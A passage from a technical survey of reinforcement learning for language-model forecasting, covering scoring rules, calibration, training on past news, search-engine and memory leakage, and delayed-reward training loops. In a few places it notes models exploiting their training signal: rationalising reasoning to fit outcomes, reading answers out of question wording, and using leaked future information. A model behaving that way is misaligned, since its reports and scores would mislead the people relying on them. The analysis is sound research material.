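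The rules also score a single surprise differently. Suppose an event happens after three rollouts forecast it at 5%, 20% and 50%. Under the log score, the reward rises by 1.39 from the first forecast to the second and by 0.92 from the second to the third. Under the Brier score, it rises by 0.26 and then 0.39. The log score therefore separates the 5% forecast more sharply from the other two, while the Brier score puts relatively more weight on the difference between 20% and 50%.

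The table gives the results on the test questions, with five forecasts per question. AUC is the probability that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't, so random guessing would give 0.5. The second column follows from the rules' definitions.

| Reward | Weight at 10% relative to 50% | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | AUC | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
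| Log | 2.8 | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 1 | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.5 | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 12 | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.0008 | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| None (before training) | | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

All five runs improved the Brier score significantly. Always answering 27%, the share of yes outcomes in the training data, would have scored about 0.204 on the test. The original model beat that score by 0.018, and the best trained models beat it by about 0.039, more than twice as much. Beta(8,8) did worst, which fits the fact that it gives almost no reward for telling 5% from 15%. Most of these events had a low chance of happening (28.5% of the test questions resolved to yes).

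The order of the other four is much less certain because each had only one training run in the main comparison. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds each, the Brier-trained models had Brier scores between 0.1635 and 0.1682, a range more than nine times the 0.0005 gap in the table. On average, the log-trained models had the better Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), and the difference in AUC disappeared. The log-trained models were still better calibrated, with an average error of 0.043 against 0.066, although one of their three runs reached 0.063.

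### Bias, information and noise

A better Brier score can come from several kinds of improvement. To separate them, Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model that two of them, Ville Satopää and Tetlock, had published with others in 2021. Its three parts are:

- bias, a tendency to forecast too high or too low overall;
- information, the part of the variation between forecasts that tracks what will happen;
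- noise, the part that has nothing to do with what will happen.

The next table shows how much each part contributed to the improvement, as a percentage of the original model's Brier score. Negative numbers mean that the part got worse.

| Reward | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
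| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

For four of the five rewards, more than half of the gain came from reducing bias, and the trained models gave many more low probabilities than the original model. This is expected from the sample-size calculation, because every outcome helps teach a model that most proposed events don't happen, while far fewer outcomes help teach it which ceasefire reports to trust.

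The first lesson might not have required reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can get credit for correcting a distortion that a simpler, separate calibrator, applied to the finished forecasts, could have fixed. They recommend comparing the two methods with the same data and computing budget, which Turtel and colleagues did not do.

The contrast between the log and Brier rewards was more consistent than the ranking of their scores. Across the three seeds, the Brier-trained models again gained more information, and the log-trained models had less bias and noise. This matters in practice because averaging several forecasts removes noise but can't add information that all of them lack. Taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier-trained model's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627. Someone who acts on single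 forecasts may prefer the steadier log-trained model.

The reason the profiles differ is less clear. The Brier-trained model wrote more than twice as many tokens as the log-trained one, and the models trained on the two rewards with the largest information gains wrote the longest answers. The extra information may therefore come from longer reasoning, which also uses more computing. Turtel and colleagues used the same training settings for all five rewards, and some might do better with settings tuned for them.

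### Replacing the result of a game with a win rate

Averaging can also happen before the model receives the reward. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) tried this in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, using games from the National Football League (NFL), the top league in American football. A game consists of short plays, and before each one a forecaster can estimate the chance that the team with the ball will win the game. Bookmakers also update their odds during the game, so a strong reference forecast is available at every point.

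Earlier research on calibration mostly concerned questions with a fixed correct answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for being right and added a proper score for its stated confidence, which improved calibration without reducing accuracy. Football outcomes are not fixed in this way, because a team can win from a certain position one week and lose from the same position the next.

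Singh and colleagues first scored each forecast against the actual result of the game. This failed because the reward pulled the model towards whichever result had occurred. All the plays in a game share one result, so having many of them helps less than it might seem. *The Blown Lead Paradox* (2026), a study of published win probabilities, covers 1,848 NFL games. At any given minute of play, that is enough to detect an error of ten percentage points in only about five kinds of position.

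They then replaced the result with an *empirical win rate*, the share of past games won from similar states of play. A state might combine the score, the time left and the position of the ball. If teams have won 70% of the time from such a state, the four forecasts from the Polymarket section, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, earn rewards of −0.01, 0, −0.01 and −0.04. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of +0.005, +0.015, +0.005 and −0.025. The win rate gives these advantages on every question, while actual results would give them only on average over many games.

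With 100 independent past games, the typical error of the target falls from 46 percentage points, for a single result, to 4.6. The method also removes the delay, because the reward is available immediately, even during the game.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained in this way, without written reasoning, became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a much stronger general model with no training for the task. However, the trained model, the general model and a simple table-based estimator all had the same Brier score, and the market's was slightly better. Singh and colleagues attribute the market's lead to live information about the game that the other three lacked. This is plausible because three very different forecasters reached the same score from the same inputs.

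The match with the table also shows the limit of the reward. Its target is an average over past games, so it can't reward a model for knowing things the states omit. If the quarterback has just injured his hand and the model lowers its forecast accordingly, the model scores worse against the win rate for similar positions, although scoring against actual results would eventually reward the adjustment.

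### Keeping the update away from the reasoning

Singh and colleagues report a second problem when the football model reasoned in writing before giving its forecast. Training made its arguments incoherent. In one rollout, the model might write that a three-point lead is safe and forecast 90%, and in another, that the opponents have time to score and forecast 70%. If the team wins, training makes the whole first rollout more likely to recur, including its argument, even if the second argument was sounder. Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained on single outcomes may learn to write explanations that fit the result instead of drawing conclusions from the evidence it had.

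One remedy is to leave out the reasoning and predict directly, as the best-calibrated football model did. The other is a *gradient mask*, which adds one factor to the usual update:

sum over all steps t of mₜ × (R − b) × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The factor mₜ is 1 for the tokens that state the forecast and 0 for the reasoning. Search-R1 used the same method to exclude retrieved passages. The model still writes its reasoning and reads it before answering, but the reward no longer directly trains those tokens. Singh and colleagues found that, with this method, the forecast still followed from the reasoning. Training on the forecast can still change the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both.

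Another experiment supports the same conclusion. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) describes a system by Gao and Wang that reads a set of probabilities directly from the model, so calculus gives the exact direction for improving them. The ordinary policy-gradient update for the written reasoning was 7 to 12 times as large as this exact update, and results worsened as they included more of it.

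Which part to mask depends on where the reward does harm. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) does the reverse, masking the answer and training the reasoning. It does this for a method that rewards agreement with the majority of the model's own answers, because the model can earn that reward by always giving one popular answer.

Masking everything before the forecast has a serious drawback for a search agent. It also masks the search queries, which removes the reward's direct influence on what the agent looks up. The football model didn't need to search because its prompt described the game. The five-rule study shows that reasoning doesn't always have to be masked. Turtel and colleagues trained all of it on single outcomes, and forecasts improved, although they didn't test whether the reasoning stayed coherent.

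### Coups and mergers

Football suits empirical rates unusually well. The rules rarely change, thousands of past plays resemble the current one, and a few numbers describe most of what matters. A possible coup, by contrast, has few close precedents, and the analyst has to decide whether the comparison should include all countries with recent protests or only those where the army has intervened before.

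The choice involves a trade-off. With n independent precedents and a difference b between their average chance and the chance of the event in question, the expected squared error of the target is

p(1 − p) / n + b²

Suppose a merger has a 70% chance of completion. A completion rate estimated from five close precedents has a typical error of 20 points from chance alone. Using a hundred looser precedents reduces that error to under five points, but they may include deals that faced no competition inquiry, which makes b larger. More training on the same rate can't remove b, because if the rate is ten points too high, the model learns to forecast ten points too high.

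A single actual outcome, by contrast, is a very poor estimate of the chance, but the errors cancel when outcomes are averaged. The average over about 21 independent questions of the same kind has a typical error of ten percentage points, and the error keeps shrinking as questions are added. An empirical rate is therefore most useful when good precedents are plentiful and training questions are few. For unusual events, which have few of either, some developers use another forecast, such as a market price, as a guide.

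### Does averaging solve the problem, as in next-token prediction?

Language models already learn from a huge number of chance outcomes during their initial training, when they predict the next token of existing texts. Each position shows only one of the many tokens that could have come next, and even a model with excellent probabilities gets a bad score when the text contains a typo. Training still works because the noise averages out over many examples and developers gradually lower the learning rate, which shrinks later updates. On this view, the same methods already solve the problem of noisy forecasting outcomes.

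The argument is right that chance outcomes that are correct on average slow learning without changing its goal, and Turtel and colleagues' models improved with only a few thousand of them. The football study doesn't contradict this, since its win rates are averages of outcomes. But initial training uses trillions of tokens, and no forecasting dataset comes close. Next-token training also compares the model's probabilities for all possible tokens directly with the token that occurred, whereas a reasoning forecaster learns by trial and error from sampled text, so chance in the outcome also affects hundreds of reasoning tokens.

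Levy's (2025) Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested the effect of chance with school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. In one condition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was rewarded for getting close to the true answer. In another, a program treated the true answer as a probability, drew a random outcome of 0 or 100, and based the reward on that outcome. A third condition rewarded only the format.

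After training on 512 examples, the model answered about 75% of questions correctly when trained with true answers and 67.5% when rewarded only for format. With random outcomes it averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. Levy concluded that the noise usually did harm. But that average is only one standard deviation below the format-only result, so the evidence is stronger that 512 random outcomes didn't help than that they did harm. The learning rate fell during training, as the next-token argument recommends.

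Levy also trained models on real resolved questions, with access to old versions of Wikipedia articles, and the models ended up answering 50% to every question. Models trained to match Polymarket prices learned much more. In a note added in October 2026, Levy wrote that the experiments had divided rewards by their standard deviation, and that this weakens the results for training on outcomes. But dividing rewards this way usually makes models overconfident, so it doesn't readily explain why these models answered 50%.

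Averaging also fails when the recorded outcomes are wrong. Bridgewater (2026), an investment firm, used reinforcement learning to train models on partly incorrect labels. Their reasoning became 5–24% shorter than that of models trained on clean data. In tests with half the labels wrong, removing the division by the standard deviation didn't solve the problem. A forecasting question resolved incorrectly is the same kind of error. If a news-reading program regularly misses mergers that close quietly, a larger dataset will teach the model more firmly that mergers fail.

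## Training on past events as if they were still ahead: Future-as-Label and OpenForesight

Correcting a small error in a model's forecasts can take thousands of related questions, and prediction markets produce them slowly. News archives can supply far more, because newspapers report outcomes every day. A model whose training data ends in June 2024 can still forecast the US election that November, and a program can score the forecast immediately, as long as the model can't access later news.

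### From a Guardian report to a reward

On 17 July 2025 the Guardian's live blog covered the Ukrainian parliament's vote to make Yulia Svyrydenko prime minister. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, turned the report into a forecasting exercise in five steps:

1. A language model reads the article and writes a question: who will become Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July? It adds a line of background, a rule for settling the question and the answer.
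2. A second model checks that the article really settles the question, and rewrites any wording that gives the answer away.
3. A retrieval program searches a stored collection of about a million news articles for the five most relevant passages, using only articles from at least a month before the resolution date.
4. The forecasting model reads the question and the passages, reasons in writing, and gives one name with a probability.
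5. Another model compares that name with the stored answer, and a program computes the reward. Svyrydenko at 30% would earn 1.51, and a different politician at 60% would earn −0.36.

This question belonged to the validation set, which the researchers used to compare designs. Training questions went through essentially the same steps, with zero to five passages in the prompt. As in the Polymarket study, the model doesn't choose its own searches.

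### Future-as-Label: questions written before the cutoff

For *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues used a program that picks a cutoff date in a news collection and uses only the news before it to write a yes-or-no question about an event that should resolve later. A separate model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, then reads later news and decides what happened. This *resolver* never sees the forecasts, so the model being trained can't earn a better reward by influencing it. Turtel and colleagues discarded questions that the resolver couldn't settle with high confidence.

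Future-as-Label trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. One pass through these questions in batches of 32 takes 160 updates. Both test sets used forecast dates from February 2025 onwards. One contained 500 questions from the same generator as the training questions, and the other contained 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting platform Metaculus.

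| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated | Calibration error, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| The same, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

Training improved the Brier score by 27% on Metaculus questions and by 19% on the generated questions. It halved the calibration error on the Metaculus questions and cut it by about two thirds on the generated ones. The trained model also beat one with seven times as many parameters. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model improved the forecasts little, so random variation between its answers was not the main problem.

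Before training, however, the model did barely better than always answering 50%. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put the share of Metaculus yes-or-no questions that resolve to yes at about 30%. If that held for these 293 questions, always answering 30% would have scored 0.21, much better than the untrained model and level with the larger one. Learning how rarely proposed events happen could therefore account for more than half of the gain, though the trained model scored about 0.03 better than 0.21. It also beat the larger model, but the larger model was untrained, and the result gives no reason to think that it would have gained less from the same training.

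### OpenForesight: questions that ask for a name

Chandak and colleagues object to yes-or-no questions because bad reasoning has an even chance of reaching the right answer. A model that misreads an article about a merger may still forecast the correct outcome, and training then reinforces the misreading. Bad reasoning is unlikely to produce the right answer to an open-ended question when that answer is a specific name, such as Yulia Svyrydenko. Chance still plays a part, though, and a well-argued answer can turn out wrong.

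The OpenForesight dataset uses articles from five outlets, dated June 2023 to April 2025. DeepSeek-v3 wrote three questions for each article, and Llama-4-Maverick checked them.

| Stage | Questions remaining |
|---|---|
| Generated from 248,321 articles | 744,963 |
| The article clearly settles the question | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Wording no longer gives the answer away | 150,500 |
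| Answer is of a suitable, non-numeric type | 62,279 |
| Resolved after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

More than 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer, despite instructions against it. When Chandak and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 30,000 raw questions, its forecasts got worse, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the wording. Removing the giveaways made the same amount of data useful. With all the filters applied, 10,000 questions produced a better model than those 30,000. *Curating the Future* (2026), the conference version of the paper, centers on this finding.

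Grading open-ended answers requires a judge that treats "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" as the same person. Chandak and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3-4B, as the judge during training and a larger one, Llama-4-Scout, for testing. The two agreed on about 97% of answers. When the researchers checked answers to 207 questions themselves, they agreed with the grading in at least 95% of cases. Most answers are one to three words long, which leaves little room for text that could sway the judge.

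The reward has two parts. If q is the stated probability, the Brier part is 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. An answer with a true chance p of being right then earns, on average,

2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

Honesty (q = p) is best and earns p². But for a guess with a 10% chance that is only 0.01, and answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero earns 0, so the model has almost no reason to guess. Trained on this part alone, it answered "Unknown" to about 40% of the questions. Chandak and colleagues therefore added one point for every correct answer, which raises the average reward to

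p + p² − (q − p)²

The same guess now earns 0.11. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so the model still scores best by stating its actual confidence. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy rose without worsening the Brier measure. Rewarding accuracy alone made the model so overconfident that it scored below zero on that measure, worse than if it had stated zero confidence in every answer.

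In another experiment, the researchers compared training on 20,000 open-ended questions, 20,000 yes-or-no questions from the platform Manifold, and a mixture of 10,000 of each. Open-ended training raised accuracy on open-ended questions from 19.3% to 22.4% but didn't help with yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Yes-or-no training helped with the Metaculus questions but did little for the open-ended ones. Training on the mixture helped with both types. The experiment is a poor test of the argument about noisy rewards because the Manifold questions went back five years, so the model could have earned rewards by remembering their outcomes.

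The final model, OpenForecaster-8B, was trained on the full dataset and 2,000 Metaculus questions. Most of its training questions were open-ended, and it was most competitive on that format. On 302 open-ended questions from May to August 2025, drawn from outlets absent from the training data, it had a better Brier measure than GPT-OSS-120B, a model 15 times its size, though several larger models gave the right answer more often. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, GPT-OSS-120B was well ahead.

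The training also improved the model's calibration on three tests that don't involve forecasting: SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge, and the academic tests MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Its long-range forecasts also contradicted one another less, for example when it had to forecast both an event and its opposite. These contradictions fell by 44%, measured by how much a trader could profit from them. These improvements suggest that the training taught the model to state suitable confidence in general, in addition to whatever it taught about world events.

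### Old pages with new information

Both projects used stored news because live search engines are bad at hiding the future. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, collected examples of later information passing through date filters. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, then measured the problem on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions and found four ways in which it happens:

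- Someone updates an old page. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- A sidebar shows recent news. An article from 2016 appeared next to an item about a missile launch in December 2023.
- The date is wrong. A page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023.
- Something is missing. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a reader could infer that none had started by 2024.

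With Google's date filter, searches for 71% of questions returned at least one page with strong evidence of the outcome, and searches for 41% returned at least one that stated it outright. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. Older cutoffs leaked more because the pages had more time to change. On 93 questions for which a page stated the answer, GPT-OSS-120B had a Brier score of 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that leaked strong evidence. El Lahib and colleagues chose these questions because pages had leaked their answers, so the gap measures the effect of a leak when one occurs, and the average effect across all questions would be smaller.

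Newer search services have the same fault. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded search results while questions were open, then repeated the searches for 60 of them after they had resolved. Even with date filters, the new results practically revealed the outcome for 43% of questions with Serper, 60% with Tavily and 92% with Exa. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.080 with Exa's filtered results, compared with 0.224 with results recorded while the questions were open. Market prices scored 0.176 on the benchmark's full set of 144 questions, so a forecaster that beats the market by a wide margin on past events has probably seen the answers. A stricter filter that required a date would discard most documents, because only 36.8% had one.

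Search rankings can leak information about later events even when every page is old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. A stored archive doesn't fully solve this, because the model that ranks its articles may have learned from later text. Chandak and colleagues, for example, ranked articles from 2024 with a model released in 2025.

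Leaks inflate test scores, and in training they also teach the wrong skill, because an agent that can find the result in one search doesn't need to learn to piece together evidence. *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) compares training examples collected with and without a program that blocks later information. With the block, the agent's accuracy fell, but it searched more often, and the dates in its queries typically spanned more than 300 days instead of fewer than 150.

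Recording search results in advance, as Tao and colleagues did, prevents these leaks. But an agent gets no results for a query that wasn't recorded, which makes this method awkward for training an agent to search. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets agents search 18.8 million stored news articles freely but hides those dated after the cutoff. It takes each article's date from the page's own data or, if that is missing, uses the date when a crawler saved the page. If an editor changed an article after publication but before the crawler saved it, the new text can still appear under the old date.

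The one-month gap in OpenForesight guards against errors of this kind but also hides the most recent legitimate evidence. It fails when a newspaper reports an event more than a month late. For their test questions, Chandak and colleagues had a model search for the true resolution date and removed questions that had resolved too early, which left 64%. They skipped this check for the training data because of its cost.

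Some systems filter search results for leaks before the agent reads them. In *OracleProto* (2026), 1.37% of 10,000 filtered results still stated a fact from after the cutoff. If such leaks occurred independently, an agent reading 50 filtered results would have about an even chance of seeing at least one, though many of the leaked facts would be irrelevant to its question.

### Leaks from the model's memory

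Hiding later news doesn't help if the model remembers the outcome from its original training. Turtel and colleagues state that all their training events came after the model's knowledge cutoff, but Qwen3's developers never published a cutoff. When Chandak and colleagues asked the Qwen3 models for it, the answer was usually October 2023 or June 2024. The cutoff is only certain to be before the models' release in April 2025, and that release came after the training events in both projects and possibly after some of the test events in *Future-as-Label*. The model's near-chance scores before forecasting training suggest that it remembered little.

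A faint memory can still do a lot. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model it as a pull towards the outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w runs from 0 (no memory) to 1 (full memory). The pull multiplies the error by 1 − w and the Brier score by (1 − w)². If the forecast without memory is 40% and the event happens, the Brier score is 0.36. With w = 0.5, the forecast rises to 70% and the score drops to 0.09, which is three quarters of the reduction that full memory would give. In training, the reward would favour rollouts that drew on memory of the outcome.

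Researchers usually test for leakage, where a model remembers an answer instead of predicting it, by comparing the model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie showed that lower scores after the cutoff don't prove leakage. They tested five leading models only on questions that had resolved after their cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the older ones. The models had no answers to remember, but they knew more about the circumstances of events close to their cutoff. A sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff is better evidence of leakage, as is a comparison with a similar model whose knowledge ends earlier. With these methods, Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage among current models and no significant leakage in five others that the usual comparison would have flagged.

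*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 470 Metaculus questions and found that telling a model to disregard what it knows is not a reliable remedy.

Training on one question can also reveal the answer to another. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model that has learned who won an election has an unfair advantage if training then asks who will win the primaries. Putting the questions in date order avoids this, but the model then makes each forecast just after learning the preceding news, so it practices only short-range forecasting. Chandak and colleagues tried both date order and random order and saw no notable difference.

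### Questions that exist because something happened

Newspapers mostly report things that happen, so a question written from a news report can reveal that the event took place. The question about Ukraine assumes that the country will get a new prime minister by 17 July. A forecaster with news only up to mid-June would first have had to predict that change. Training on such questions can teach a model who is likely to take over when a government changes, but not how often governments change.

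Other questions are too odd for anyone to have asked beforehand. One in the validation set asks which former governor of the Bank of England a Guardian article will name in criticising "moral hazards". Paleka and colleagues estimated that more than 90% of the questions in another news-based dataset had this fault, citing one about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Even weak classifiers answered over 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly, which suggests that the wording contains clues to the answers.

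Keeping only resolved questions can give away answers too. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If that question appears in a set of questions resolved by 2025, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. The remedy, used in the Polymarket study's test set, is to keep a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by now.

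*Future-as-Label* avoids much of this because its generator sees only news from before the cutoff. Discarding questions that the resolver marks as unclear could bring some of it back, because a completed merger makes the news, while merger talks that fade away may leave no article that settles the question.

Bosse and colleagues removed hindsight altogether by writing questions before the outcomes existed. In autumn 2025, their web-searching agents drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 news articles and company forecasts, and strict checks reduced these to 1,499. About 29% resolved to yes. More capable models forecast the questions better, as expected if forecasting them takes skill. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, compared with 0.179 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers had to wait more than three months for the questions to resolve, but anyone can then reuse them for training on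 past events. FutureWorld, covered in the next section, makes the wait part of training.

### Mistakes by the resolver

Bosse and colleagues settled their questions with three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent, and used a fourth agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5, when the three disagreed. A human expert checked 100 of the results and found four errors: two wrong yes-or-no answers, and two questions that the system should have cancelled because the necessary data didn't exist. With so small a sample, the true error rate could be anywhere between 1.6% and 9.8%. The Gemini agents tended to trust short search extracts without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source, and on their own they would not have cancelled any questions. Adding more copies of the same agent would not correct the errors they have in common.

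Small error rates matter most for unlikely events. Suppose the resolver gives the wrong answer 2% of the time, at random. An event with a true chance of 2% will then appear to happen with a frequency of

0.02 × 0.98 + 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.04

A model trained on these results learns to forecast 4%, twice the true chance. Forecasts near 50% hardly change. The log score, which *Future-as-Label* uses, makes the problem worse because it heavily penalizes a confident, correct forecast when the resolver is wrong.

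### The shrinking supply of events

Past events are useful for training only if they happened after the model's knowledge cutoff, so every newer model makes part of the existing data unusable. OpenForesight's training questions stop in April 2025. *WorldReasoner* (2026) lists August 2025 as the cutoff of GPT-5.4, so the outcomes of all those questions could be in that model's training data. Chandak and colleagues expected this and presented their procedure, which anyone can run on fresh news, as more durable than the dataset. Forecast-Dojo, published in September 2026, uses later training events, from June 2025 to February 2026.

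A developer with a new model can use only events from the months since its cutoff, and Paleka and colleagues note that developers now release models sooner after their cutoffs. Generating questions from news produces more questions from this short period than selecting them from a prediction market. OpenForesight has about 3,300 questions for each month it covers, while Forecast-Dojo, which selects suitable Polymarket events, has about 150. But many of the questions generated from a few months of news would depend on the same few crises and elections.

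One way to widen the window is to train a model only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model for which more than a century of events lies in the future. It was trained on little more than 50 billion tokens from scanned archives, a tiny fraction of what current models learn from. Keeping later knowledge out is still difficult, and an earlier historical model with 13 billion parameters knew things from after its cutoff. A three-month window also limits a current model to training on forecasts made at most three months before the outcome.

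## FutureWorld: training that waits for the outcome

Live training avoids the leaks that affect training on past events, but its rewards arrive late. Han and colleagues designed FutureWorld, published in April 2026, around a one-day wait.

### From one evening to the next

FutureWorld gathers candidate questions from 72 websites. About 2,050 remain after filtering for a typical business day, and a program selects a varied set of 500 from these. Within each subject area, the program converts the questions into vectors that represent their meaning, groups similar ones into clusters and draws one from each cluster. The draw favours typical questions, so a question one standard deviation further from the centre of its cluster than another is 37% as likely to be picked.

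At 20:00 the agent receives the 500 questions, each about an event due to be settled the next day. It must search Google at least once before giving a probability, and can search again if needed. It answers every question four times, producing 2,000 rollouts each evening.

Standard reinforcement-learning software needs a reward as soon as a rollout ends. Han and colleagues therefore modified one such program, Verl-Tool, to save each rollout to disk, including the queries, search results and forecast. They call the new version verl-tool-future. The next evening, the system looks up the outcomes and adds a reward to each stored rollout. The reward is the negative Brier score, or −1 if the answer contained no valid probability. The system then runs a GRPO update, leaving the search results out of the loss as Search-R1 did. Meanwhile, it has already sent out the next 500 questions.

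The rollouts are therefore at most one round old when their rewards arrive. For Tuesday's questions, whose rewards arrive on Wednesday, the rollouts are one round old if the agent answers before Tuesday's update and current if it answers afterward.

### Eight days of training

Han and colleagues trained three small open models with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters on two graphics processors. They saved a copy of each model after every day of training. After eight days, they gave all the copies the same set of questions about the following day.

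Using one set for all copies was important because question difficulty changes from day to day. When Han and colleagues tested six leading commercial and open agents on FutureWorld's public benchmark for four days in a row, all six did much worse on the third day.

Accuracy generally rose over the eight days for all three models, while the Brier score and calibration error fell. The models improved in most subject areas. In a separate four-day experiment with the 3-billion-parameter model, training on more questions per day generally worked better.

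This is good evidence that the loop works, but weaker evidence of how much forecasting skill the models gained. With 500 questions, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. All the questions also concerned the same day, so one surprise in the financial markets could have affected many of them.

Some of the improvement may have come from learning the answer format. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored zero in one benchmark test because it almost never followed the instructions for formatting its answer. When Han and colleagues calculated Brier scores in the eight-day comparison, they counted malformed answers as forecasts of 50%. A model could therefore have improved just by learning to write a valid number near the usual rate of yes answers.

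The trained models also did better on most benchmark question types, which were not in their training data. These include predicting which of 22 listed words Google will use on an earnings call, and predicting the price of hogs in yuan per kilogram. But Han and colleagues had GPT-5.5 choose relatively simple questions for this test, because both trained and untrained models often failed on the harder ones. The gains on the whole benchmark would probably be smaller.

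The improvement in calibration is a little surprising because Han and colleagues normalised the rewards within each group of four. In standard GRPO, that includes dividing by the standard deviation, which made other forecasters overconfident. Eight days may have been too short for the harm to outweigh the early gains. The models learned from only about 2,600 outcomes, roughly half as many as Future-as-Label used.

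### Answers that arrive too late

The models would have learned from 4,000 outcomes if every answer had arrived on time. Over five observed days, the system could not find the answer to 35.65% of the questions at the scheduled hour. Some events had been postponed or cancelled. Others had happened, but the source, often a government body, had not published the result yet. Han and colleagues discarded all of these questions. Waiting one more evening would have reduced the loss to 20% and provided about 400 usable questions a day instead of 322. Their benchmark does wait the extra evening, since it has no updates to keep on schedule.

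Discarding a question removes all four of its rollouts, so the comparison within each remaining group stays fair. But it changes the mix of questions, because official statistics often arrive late, unlike share prices and football results. The agent therefore gets less practice with official statistics than the original 500 questions would have given it.

A worse problem arises if the answer itself affects how quickly it becomes available. A website may announce a product launch within the hour but never announce that a launch failed to happen. Suppose the true chance of an event is p, and the system finds a fraction a of the yes answers on time and a fraction b of the no answers. Among the questions that remain, the share of yes answers is

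pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

If a and b are equal, this is p, and late answers only reduce the amount of data. But suppose the true answer is yes for 30 of 100 questions, and the system finds 27 of the 30 yes answers and 37 of the 70 no answers on time. It keeps 64 questions, close to FutureWorld's actual share, and 42% of them are yes. The model would learn to forecast 42% when the correct rate is 30%, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help. Han and colleagues do not report whether late answers differed from on-time ones in this way, but comparing the answers that arrived on the first evening with those that arrived on the second would be enough to check.

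Questions about whether something will happen by a deadline have this bias because only a yes can be known before the deadline. Suppose each question asks whether a minister will resign within 90 days, and 30% do, at times spread evenly over the period. After a month, a tenth of the first batch has resolved, and every answer is yes. A system that trained on rewards as they came in would see only resignations for the first three months and learn to always predict them. The Polymarket test set avoids this bias by keeping only questions whose scheduled close has passed, but doing the same in training would delay the use of outcomes that are already known.

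### From one day to ninety

FutureWorld tested a delay of one day, and Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work. Other researchers have mostly tried to avoid the wait. In the table of training methods that Xu and colleagues compiled for their August 2026 survey, FutureWorld is the only entry labelled as a live environment. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), published in November, lists delay as a weakness of outcome rewards and uses written marking criteria, which can be applied at once. It is therefore still unknown whether the method works with a delay of months, which matters because many useful forecasts concern elections, court cases and mergers that take that long.

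If FutureWorld kept its daily schedule but used questions about events 90 days away, then after the first 90 days, 90 batches would be waiting for outcomes at any time, with 45,000 questions and 180,000 stored rollouts. Storing them would be easy, but the rewards would be a problem because each would be for a rollout from a policy 90 daily rounds old.

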